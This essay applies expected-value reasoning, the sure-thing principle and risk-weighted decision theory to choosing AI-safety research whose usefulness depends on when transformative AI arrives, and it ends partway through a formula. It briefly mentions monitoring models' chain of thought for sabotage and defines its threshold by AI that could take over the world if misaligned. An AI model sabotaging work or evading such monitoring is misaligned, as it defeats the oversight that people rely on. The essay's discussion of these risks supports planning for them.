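# How to value research that is useful only if advanced AI comes early, or only if it comes late

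## Research whose usefulness depends on when AI arrives

Some research on the risks and benefits of advanced AI is useful only if the technology arrives soon, and some only if it arrives late enough for people to finish the work and use it. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so anyone who chooses or funds such a project has to value it under uncertainty.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, that a book meant to change how people think about AI takes about five years to have much effect. The author has to plan the book, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to come out, and then it takes another year or more to influence the world. A new research field takes longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds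 of practitioners, but it would have had almost nothing to offer if advanced AI had arrived two years after that conversation.

Current language models write out their reasoning as text (their "chain of thought") before they answer. In a July 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord counts people's ability to read this text as an unexpected gift to safety. Using only existing techniques, a small team could draw up rules for an AI company's staff to check the text for signs of sabotage, and the company could have the rules in force within months. The rules would help if the decisive systems are similar to today's, but they would probably do little for a 2040 system with a different design. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models or transformers, the type of network on which these models run.

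So the book is useful if advanced AI takes more than about five years to arrive. If AI comes sooner, the book will fail because hardly anyone will have read it yet. The monitoring rules are useful if AI arrives before the technology changes. They would be ready in time in almost every scenario, and they lose their value only as they stop fitting the technology, which could happen in three years or take fifteen.

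### Terms, and some questions that people run together

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Ord sets the threshold at a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned (that is, if it pursued aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold to help planners, since for many purposes a plan should produce results before that point, and the upheaval would probably disrupt one that matured later. A person's *AI timelines* are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. An *early world* is a possible future in which it arrives soon, and a *late world* is one in which it arrives later. The cut-off between them depends on the project. For a book begun at the end of 2026, the natural cut-off is the end of 2031.

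The *payoff date* of a piece of work is the date by which researchers have finished it, other people have adopted it and it can make a difference. The *expected value* of the work is the sum of its values in each possible world, each multiplied by that world's probability. *Marginal value* is the difference that one more unit of work makes, given everything that others will do, so a research field can be enormously valuable even if its two-hundredth member adds very little.

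Whether to take on a project with a distant or conditional payoff depends on how likely each AI timeline is, how much the work would achieve in it, and whether someone could do the work later instead. Arguments about timelines often address only the probabilities. Ord notes that many people who talk about a transformation within a few years think it has a decent chance and would matter a great deal, not that it is the most likely outcome. More conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own probability distribution, and much of the disagreement comes from one side talking about importance and the other about probability.

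How much a project achieves can depend entirely on when advanced AI arrives. In the Wiblin interview, Ord gives the example of a European alternative to the leading American AI projects. Starting one would be pointless with two years to go, but could be the most important thing to do with ten. His story of a town beneath a volcano is more useful for deciding what can wait. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan at once. The earthworks are also worth building in case the eruption comes later. The odds of an early eruption are not enough to determine whether construction must start this year, because that also depends on how long the work takes.

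Most projects lie somewhere between research that is useful only if advanced AI comes early and research that is useful only if it comes late. Policy work inside an AI company, emergency planning in government and tests for models already in use can all help within a year or so. A doctorate, a major career change or the training of promising students usually takes several years to produce enough benefit to justify the effort. Ord's list of slow work also includes doing foundational research, starting organisations, building movements and working up to a senior post in government. Most such work achieves less than quicker options over the next three years, but it can achieve far more over a longer period because the results compound. For example, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income over a career, and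 more than 10,000 people have joined since.

Some problems also need years of thought. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut the number of bombers that could reach each other's soil, each had to prove that it had made the cuts. Someone eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord argues that people who have spent less than a day on how to verify an AI treaty have no good basis for calling it impossible.

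### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The range of credible dates is very wide, and its early end moved sharply earlier in November 2026. Some of the shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The first of the milestones its members forecast is an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value above its human software engineers. In April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to replace a company's whole research staff, would likely arrive during 2027. Lifland's own median for that milestone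 had been about 2030, according to a statement the blogger Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by a report of 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence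 within a year.

It is hard to know how far to trust the METR estimate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported, and OpenAI has since published richer data on its own research that shows only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the well-known charts imply, and that the gap is growing. But the sceptics have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical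 questions, did worst, along with the general public, while AI company leaders mostly predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", which seems reasonable on such thin evidence.

Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, his estimate was 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A chart that Ord reproduces shows that the average forecast time to AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

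The figures below look more contradictory than they are, because they concern different events.

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder: a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
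| Top-Expert-Dominating AI: at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Full automation of AI research and development | Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Full automation of remote work | Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as Forethought reports | Median 2045 |
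| Transformative AI, on Ord's threshold | Toby Ord, Forethought, 2026 | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years; about 1 in 5 within five years |

Greenblatt and Ord both gave their figures before the METR report appeared. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so he may well put the dates earlier now.

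Ord's 2038 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 differ partly because they are dates for different thresholds. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant graduate who has never held a job, and that it could need anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. So the world could still look fairly ordinary in 2030 even if a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027. The dates also differ because Ord thinks that AI systems improving their successors will probably not set off an explosion in capability, while Lifland and colleagues expect one to begin next year.

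The AI Futures forecasts also give the chance that a milestone arrives by a given date if nobody deliberately slows AI development, whereas a planner needs the overall chance, which includes the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The overall chance that it arrives before 2028 is then 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%.

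### Why a single year misleads

Ord thinks most people are mistaken to argue over whether timelines are short or long, and should have "broad timelines" instead. His first reason is that experts disagree, and they draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields that no one person is well placed to judge. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that a peer who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, but between peers that happens about half the time. His other reason is that the experts' own distributions are wide, even those of people famous for early dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

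Disagreement among experts is a reason to use a wide range of arrival dates, but widening the range does not correct an error that the experts share, and Todd's scores suggest that they did share one. If nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, it is better to move the whole distribution earlier than to stretch it at both ends. A narrow range is still hard to defend, because Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher changed by about three years within three months.

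A median arrival date leaves out most of what a planner needs. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that advanced AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A government told only the median, 2030, would prepare for the next term. It would have no plan for arrival in the current term (28%) and would start no work that could use the extra time if AI arrived after the next term (37%).

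Two people can share Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI and still value the same research differently. Suppose one is certain that it will arrive between 2036 and 2040, and the other has Ord's full distribution. For the first, a book that takes five years to write is certain to come out in time, and rules for monitoring today's models are nearly useless. The second sees about a 20% chance that the book comes out too late, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time. The second also sees a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, when the monitoring rules may still fit the systems in use.

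Zvi wants any plan to avoid assuming there is time beyond 2027, and to still hold up if the decisive events come later. This is too strict for single projects, since no book begun now could meet both conditions. It makes more sense as a requirement for all of a community's work combined, and Ord also thinks of breadth mainly as a property of the whole portfolio. A wide distribution over when AI will arrive does not settle which scenarios any one person should work on. Greenblatt's is fairly wide, but he still thinks most people should concentrate on scenarios where AI comes early, because he expects their work to matter more there.

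## Why a payoff confined to some worlds still counts

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. The first will do 100 units of good if transformative AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. The foundation puts the chance of a late arrival at 0.3. The second will do 20 units of good whenever AI arrives. The first project will probably do no good, but it is still the better choice because its expected value is 0.3 × 100 = 30 units, compared with 20 for the second.

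Written out in full, the expected value of an act counts only the difference it makes in each world:

value of an act = the sum, over all worlds, of P(world) × (how well that world goes with the act − how well it goes without it)

In a world where the work is useless, the bracketed term is zero, so that world doesn't change the sum. The 70% chance of an early world reduces the first project's expected value by 70%, and there is no further discount for being unlikely to be useful.

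Reviewers can easily count the same risk twice. A reviewer who has already multiplied a project's value by 0.3, the chance that AI comes late, may feel that the project is still too speculative, halve the result to 15 and fund the other project. The halving is a mistake if it reflects the chance that AI comes early, because the 0.3 already covers that. It should reflect only a separate risk of failure. For example, if 100 was the value of a solution and the researchers have only an even chance of finding one in a late world, the project is worth 15. Reviewers should also subtract any harm the project does. If it takes staff away from urgent work and so does 10 units of damage in early worlds, the expected harm is 0.7 × 10, or 7, and a project worth 30 is worth 23 instead.

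By the same arithmetic, the late-world project has a higher expected value than the sure 20 whenever the chance of a late world is above 0.2. Two trustees who put that chance at 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore both choose the project, despite their large disagreement about AI timelines.

### Worlds that cannot decide between two options

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and thought that almost no other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance".

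Savage left the principle informal. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) traces two of his formal axioms back to it. The first requires that when two acts have the same consequences in some set of worlds, a person's preference between the acts must not depend on what those shared consequences are. The second requires that someone who prefers one outcome to another outright must also prefer it within any set of worlds that has some chance of being actual. For AI timelines, the second axiom means that a benefit must not become worse than a smaller one merely because AI came early.

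The first axiom is more useful for choosing research. Suppose a textbook would be worth 100 in late worlds and a new research group 80, and both would be useless in early ones. The textbook has the higher expected value whether the probability of late worlds is 0.3 or 0.03, because both values are multiplied by the same probability. Someone choosing between the two can therefore assume that AI will arrive late and ask which would help more. They could do the same if both projects were worth 40 in early worlds, because the options only need to do equally well there.

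The shortcut fails when one option is the project worth 20 in every world. That project does better than the textbook in early worlds, so the comparison again depends on the probability of an early world.

### When the research changes the odds

So far the probabilities have stayed the same whatever the foundation does. The entry *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com describes the standard set-up, in which the possible states of the world are contingencies beyond the agent's control. The arrival date of AI is only partly like that. A technique that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for the next, more capable system. Work on treaties could push the date the other way. For research of this kind the probability of each world has to depend on the act:

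expected value if you act = the sum, over all worlds, of P(world, given the act) × the value of that world, given the act

Suppose late worlds are worth 100 and early ones 50, and the chance of a late world is 0.6. Expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. A project would add 10 to the value of late worlds but cut their probability to 0.5. Expected value would then be 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 50 = 80, so the project would produce no net gain. Someone who kept the old probabilities would calculate a gain of 6 by ignoring the project's effect on when advanced AI arrives.

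A project can improve every world and still lower expected value. Suppose it adds 10 to late worlds and 2 to early ones, but cuts the chance of a late world to 0.45. Expected value falls to 0.45 × 110 + 0.55 × 52, or 78.1. Savage's businessman would approve this project if he knew that AI would come late, and also if he knew it would come early. He would still be wrong to go ahead. According to WordDisk's *Sure thing principle*, Richard Jeffrey and later Judea Pearl showed that his reasoning is valid only if the act does not change the probability of the event.

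The simpler rule can be saved by dividing up the worlds so that the choice cannot affect which one is actual. In the example where the gain disappears, there is a 0.5 chance that AI arrives late whatever happens, a 0.4 chance that it arrives early whatever happens, and a 0.1 chance that it arrives late only if nobody carries out the project. The project adds 10 in the first case, adds nothing in the second, and turns a world worth 100 into one worth 50 in the third. Its expected gain is therefore (0.5 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 0, and the sure-thing principle holds again for worlds divided this way.

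The adjustment can matter even for one researcher, who has little effect on when AI arrives but also adds little to the value of late worlds. If someone's work adds only 0.01 to that value, a fall of about 0.012 percentage points in the probability of late worlds is enough to cancel the gain. The adjustment's importance depends on the size of one effect relative to the other, which can be as large for one researcher as for a whole laboratory. The adjustment can also raise a project's estimated value. With the values above, work that did nothing except raise the chance of a late world by two percentage points would be worth 1.

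### Playing to your outs

People who expect things to go badly sometimes plan only for the worlds where things could still go well. Jeffrey Ladish recommends a version of this in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He takes the phrase from his friend Eli Rose's account of how people play the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. The player does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one is coming, even if that is unlikely.

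The sure-thing principle explains why this is good advice for a card player. If the player will lose on every other card whatever they do, those cards give no reason to choose one move over another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already described how this kind of thinking goes wrong. Amber hopes to see a company build secure delivery drones, and her adviser, Coral, tells her that the chances are close to nil. Amber suggests assuming Coral is wrong, since she can only win if that is so. Coral asks whether she says this often, and Amber answers that she says it whenever winning starts to look unlikely. Coral could perhaps accept one such assumption in a lifetime, but after several, the world Amber is planning for has almost no chance of being the real one.

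A plan's expected value falls quickly as the plan depends on more assumptions. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if AI arrives late, governments take up the research, and the technique works on the AI systems of that time, and is worth nothing otherwise. Each assumption has a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others. If the plan depended only on the first assumption, its expected value would be 50, and if it depended on the first two, 25. Either would beat an alternative that is certain to yield 20. With all three, the expected value is 12.5, so the alternative is better. A planner who accepts the assumptions one at a time, treating the earlier ones as settled, will never notice that the plan has become the worse choice.

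Multiplying in this way undervalues the plan if the assumptions tend to hold together. For example, governments with longer to prepare may be more likely to use the research. If the second and third assumptions each have a 0.7 chance once the earlier ones hold, the plan is worth 24.5 and becomes the better choice.

Ladish was answering a later essay by Yudkowsky, which proposed that people who expect humanity to fail should aim to "die with dignity". Ladish found that demotivating, but he agrees that nobody should assume an unlikely scheme will work. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

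Ladish is right if every option depends on the same assumptions. Suppose success is worth 100 and requires three things, two of which you can't influence. Each of those two has a 0.5 chance of going well, so the chance that both do is 0.25. Work that raises the chance of the third from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5, and a rival project that raises it only to 0.55 is worth 1.25. Both values include the 0.25, so you can choose between the projects as though the other two things were certain to go well. But a different option with a guaranteed value of 4 would be better than either project, and someone who forgot the 0.25 would value the first project at 10 and choose it instead.

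Several commenters on Ladish's essay had a different worry, which was that a Magic player can usually count the outs but nobody can do that for the future of AI. People who play to the outs they have thought of may ruin others they have missed. One commenter added that if one of your outs is that the next few turns go better than you fear, ordinary good play is usually better than a gamble. Ladish accepts that outs are hard to find, and says that playing to them might mean spending most of your time looking for them. That is sensible advice to investigate, but it doesn't support staking everything on one scenario.

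It is safer to weight worlds by impact than to condition on it. Weighting means estimating the probability of each world separately from the good that work could do there, then multiplying the two. Someone who conditions instead picks out the worlds where effort would matter most and plans as if one of them were certain. The figures below are invented, and each row assumes a project designed for that period.

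| AI arrives | Probability | Good the project does if AI arrives then | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
| After 10 years | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |

The best project is in the middle row, but a planner who looks only at impact will choose the one in the first row, and a planner who looks only at probability will choose the one in the last.

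Forgetting the probability does the most damage when work competes with other things a person cares about. Suppose you are choosing between two plans that both need the three even-chance assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the more ambitious plan is worth 100 and the other is worth 80, but the ambitious plan also means a year away from your family, which you count as a loss of 5. If you take the assumptions for granted, the ambitious plan looks better by 15. But its expected advantage is only one-eighth of 20, or 2.5, and you lose the 5 whether or not the assumptions hold, so the less ambitious plan is better by 2.5.

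The point also applies to plans that would hurt other people. One commenter warned that a destructive plan can look rational to someone who has unknowingly assumed that there is no other way to avoid disaster. Such a plan helps only if the assumption is true, but it usually does damage either way.

### Wanting to have made a difference

Many people will accept this arithmetic and still not want to spend ten years on a project with a 70% chance of being useless, because they want to have made a difference.

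Some of that reluctance is just a feeling that one should not choose to lose, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to weaken in *On expected utility, part 2*. His main case is a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He gives three arguments for taking the gamble, although it will almost certainly fail.

He begins with coin flips. Suppose you think a coin flip that saves two people on heads is as good as saving one for certain, that a flip for four is as good as two for certain, and so on. After seven of these ordinary even bets, you should be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a chance of about 0.8% of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better than that, since both the probability and the number saved are higher.

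For his next argument, he imagines an urn with 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It makes no difference to Bob whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since they are equally likely. So he moves Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, and so on until every ball saves ten people. Nobody's chances have changed, and the gamble now saves ten people for certain.

I expect the last argument to be the one that persuades a reluctant researcher, because it is based on what the people who need help would want. If 1,000 people are drowning, and the safe option gives each a 0.1% chance of rescue while the gamble gives each a 1% chance, all of them want you to gamble. The foundation's choice is similar if each unit of benefit is a life saved and the same 1,000 people are in danger whenever AI arrives. If the people rescued are chosen at random, the project that works whenever AI arrives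 gives each person a 2% chance, and the late-world project gives each a 3% chance. They would no longer all agree if different people were in danger in early and late worlds, because those at risk only in early worlds would gain nothing from the late-world project.

Carlsmith thinks failure is just as bad when the bet was reasonable. He warns against giving up on winning in the back of your mind, or excusing a failure afterwards because success was always a long shot. For a late-world project, this means continuing to look for ways to make it useful sooner. Raising the chance that it is ready in time from 0.3 to 0.35 would add 5 units.

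The wish to have made a difference oneself is harder to answer with examples about lives saved. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) compares someone who is averse to risk in how well the world goes with someone who is averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. The two attitudes sound alike but can lead to opposite choices. In one example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and thinks each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing may fall to about 25%. A researcher who divides the week between an early-world and a late-world project, just to be sure that something will come of it, is doing the same thing.

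Their best argument against this attitude uses a single coin flip. The table gives the value of the world under each option, where x is a small positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Suppose a coin toss decides whether advanced AI comes early (heads) or late (tails), and that the world would otherwise be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B is research that is useful only if AI comes late, so it adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is positive. The world then has an equal chance of ending up at 10 or 20 under A, and at 10 or 20 + x under B. Anyone who cares about the world should therefore choose B, however cautious they are about how the world goes. But a person who dislikes risk in their own contribution will choose A if x is small enough.

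How small depends on the person. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the good they do, A is worth √10 and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so they will refuse B until x reaches 20. (The working paper gives 2.5, which seems to be a slip.) Such a person would give up a lot of good to guarantee a contribution.

Greaves and colleagues also show what happens when several people think this way. Rio and Renzo can each take a safe option that saves two people but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either nobody or four people. Rio's risky option succeeds exactly when Renzo's fails. Each dislikes the prospect of achieving nothing, so both choose the safe option. Together they save four people and do some harm. If both had taken the risky option, they would have saved four people for certain and done no harm.

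If one researcher works on something useful only if advanced AI comes early, and another works on something useful only if it comes late, each is taking a gamble. Together they are making a safe bet, because only one of them will have wasted their time, whenever AI arrives.

Some people object less to the risk than to the probability itself. Nobody knows that the chance of a late world is 0.3. A reasonable range might be 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the late-world project worth anything from 10 to 50. A very cautious person will focus on the 10 and take the sure 20. The reply is similar. In another of the paper's examples, two people bet on opposite colours from an urn whose mixture they do not know. Neither can state their odds, but exactly one of them is certain to win. It is uncertain whose effort will count, but someone who cares only about the result has no reason to mind that. This reply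 does not cover an estimate that is too high. A person who suspects that their 0.3 is wishful thinking should lower it and recalculate.

The defence that Greaves and colleagues take most seriously is that people want their lives to be meaningful. Someone whose donation kept hundreds of children alive has done something significant, while a person who gave up just as much for work that turned out not to matter may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues reply, without claiming that this wish is immoral, that for most people who feel it, the meaning was supposed to come from helping others, and it is hard to see how choices that help others less could give a life that kind of meaning.

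I think this argument succeeds against people whose aim really is to do good. It has less force against someone who admits to wanting a career with visible results for its own sake. That is a personal goal like any other, and we can add it to the sum with a value of s. The late-world project is then worth 30 + 0.3s and the sure one 20 + s, so the sure one wins if s is above about 14. Someone who chose it would have to value their own sense of achievement more than two-thirds as much as all the good the sure project does for everyone else. Morale, by contrast, can affect how much good the project does. If people on long shots tend to lose heart and work badly, the project will do less than 100 even in late worlds, and its estimate should be lower from the start.

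### Giving extra weight to the worse outcomes

A more radical objection comes from philosophers who think it can be rational to give up some expected value for safety. One of them, Lara Buchak, rejects expected utility theory in *Risk and Rationality*. Briggs (2015), reviewing the book, calls that theory the "reigning orthodoxy" among decision theorists. Buchak summarises her alternative in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017).

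Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of a utility of 1, a 0.5 chance of 4, a 0.29 chance of 6 and a 0.01 chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so on the orthodox view it is very slightly better than the job. Buchak gets the same total by adding up improvements, weighted by their probabilities. You are certain of at least 1, with a 0.8 chance of gaining 3 more, a 0.3 chance of another 2 on top of that, and a 0.01 chance of a final 1.

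She then lets each person decide how much these chances count. A risk function r turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight, and the value of the gamble is the sum of each improvement times its weight. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p², which gives a 0.8 chance a weight of 0.64 and a 0.3 chance a weight of only 0.09. The start-up is then worth 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001, or about 3.1, and this person takes the stable job. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

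Buchak argues for allowing this on the grounds that probabilities and utilities leave a question open. Two people can agree on how likely every outcome is and how good it would be, and still disagree about how much a guaranteed minimum should count against a chance of something better. She thinks a person has to settle that question before they can reason about how to get what they want, and that weighting each outcome in proportion to its probability is only one reasonable answer. Her view is especially appealing for AI, because history will happen only once and nobody will receive the average payoff.

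This kind of caution violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose early and late worlds are equally likely. In late worlds, project F is certain to do 10 units of good, while project G has an 80% chance of doing 20 and otherwise does nothing. If both are useless in early worlds, a cautious person with r(p) = p² values F at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and G at 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, and picks G. Suppose instead that both projects would also train staff who do 10 units of good in early worlds. F is then worth 10, because it does 10 units of good in every case, and G is worth 0.81 × 10 + 0.16 × 10 = 9.7. The cautious person switches to F because of a benefit that both projects share.

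Buchak can defend the switch. The training gives F a guarantee of at least 10, which G lacks, and a person may reasonably value that. But the preference reverses if this person learns that AI will arrive late. They must then choose between a certain 10 and an 80% chance of 20, which they value at 0.64 × 20 = 12.8. So they would pay a little to have F rather than G today, and pay again to exchange it for G when the news came. Carlsmith uses the same kind of wasteful trading as evidence of a mistake. Buchak replies in her book that arguments from sure loss do not show that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, and philosophers have not settled the matter. Even if she is right, her approach is harder to use, because a planner who follows it can no longer ignore the worlds where two projects do equally well.

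Buchak's theory is not a general reason to avoid long shots, even for someone who accepts it. Suppose the foundation uses the cautious person's weights to choose between 100 in late worlds and 20 everywhere. If late worlds are the better ones, a gain there gets a weight of only 0.09, so the late-world project is worth 9, well below the sure 20. If late worlds are the worse ones, a gain there improves the worst outcomes and gets a weight of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The project is then worth 51, well above the 30 it was worth at the start. A risk-averse planner therefore has to know which worlds are likely to go badly before deciding whether a project that helps only in some of them is too risky.

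## Discounting work that may arrive too late

A slow project's chance of being useful depends partly on how slow it is. Let S(t), the *survival probability*, be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived t years from now. If a piece of work is worth v when its payoff date comes before AI does, and nothing otherwise, then

expected value = S(t) × v

Toby Ord's five-year book is a simple case. In his Forethought essay, he puts the chance that transformative AI comes first at about 1 in 5, so S(5) is about 0.8 and the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to arrive in time. Ord hesitated to write his earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close, and after it came out he believed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

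Ryan Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within five years. If the book is useless once that happens, S(5) is 0.5 and the book keeps half its value.

A project that delivers results immediately needs no discount, since S(0) = 1. A project that takes t years is a better choice only if it is more than 1/S(t) times as good. A five-year project would therefore have to be more than 1.25 times as good on Ord's figures, and more than twice as good on Greenblatt's.

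Many projects could meet either threshold. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His median of 2038 implies that S(10) is roughly 0.57, so even a ten-year project needs to be only about 1.75 times as good as an immediate one. His guess is more cautious than this calculation because he also accounts for how few people work on AI safety and governance now.

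Treating the median arrival date as a deadline is a common mistake. Greenblatt's median is five years away, and a project that pays off a month before then keeps about half its value, as does one that pays off a month after. Using the median as a deadline would give the earlier project full value and the later one none. On Ord's figures, it would overvalue a five-year book by a quarter, because it would treat the book as certain to be in time. It would also rule out every project that pays off in 2039, although such projects keep nearly half their value.

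### What a year's delay costs

If a project slips by a year, it loses its value in the worlds where AI arrives during that year. As a proportion of what the project was still worth, the loss depends on the *arrival rate*, the chance per year that AI arrives given that it has not arrived yet. In symbols, with S′(t) for the slope of S at time t,

arrival rate h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

When the rate is constant, S(t) = e^(−ht), so h = −ln S(t) / t. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years implies a rate of −ln(0.8) / 5, or about 4.5% a year. Greenblatt also gives a 25% chance of arrival within 2.5 years, which implies a rate of −ln(0.75) / 2.5, or about 11.5% a year, over that period. The survival probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5 over the next 2.5 years, so the rate rises to about 16% a year.

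| Forecast | Arrival rate per year | Value lost by a year's delay | Improvement needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, first five years | 4.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Greenblatt, first 2.5 years | 11.5% | 11% | 12% |
| Greenblatt, next 2.5 years | 16% | 15% | 18% |

The loss over a year, 1 − e^(−h), is slightly smaller than the rate h, because the rate applies to a shrinking number of worlds. The improvement needed to make up the loss, e^h − 1, is larger than the loss itself. A project whose value has fallen from 100 to 85 has to grow by about 18% to return to 100.

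Suppose a team could publish a study that would take effect in three years and be worth 100 if that is in time. Another year of work would make it 20% better, and a second extra year would add 10% more.

| Payoff date | Value if in time | Expected value, Ord | Expected value, Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 100 | 87 | 69 |
| 4 years | 120 | 100 | 71 |
| 5 years | 132 | 106 | 66 |

The team should take both extra years on Ord's figures but only one on Greenblatt's, and even that one is barely worth taking. In general, a team should keep improving its work as long as the work's value grows each year by a percentage larger than the arrival rate.

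Starting a project late reduces its value as much as finishing it late. If a funder takes six months to approve a project that would have delivered its benefits in four and a half years, the project loses about 2% of its value on Ord's figures and 8% on Greenblatt's. A careful review can easily be worth a 2% loss. An 8% loss is harder to justify, particularly if the funder would have approved the project without the review.

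A constant rate is only a convenient approximation. Ord's 10% chance of arrival within three years implies a rate of about 3.5% a year at first and 6% in years four and five, and the rate averages 6.7% from then until his median of 2038. After 2038 it averages less than 2%, because he leaves a 10% chance that AI takes more than a century. A constant 4.5% would make the chance of such a long wait only about 1%. The rate also falls in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord divides by presidential term, from about 17% a year in the next term to 11% in the one after. On all these forecasts, a delay reduces a project's value most when it spans the years in which AI is most likely to appear. On Ord's, postponing a payoff from 2045 to 2046 would probably reduce the value by only a few per cent, although more than half of it has gone by then.

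Work that can go out of date is much more urgent than these rates suggest. If a project is useful only when AI arrives after its payoff date t and before some expiry date u,

expected value = (S(t) − S(u)) × v

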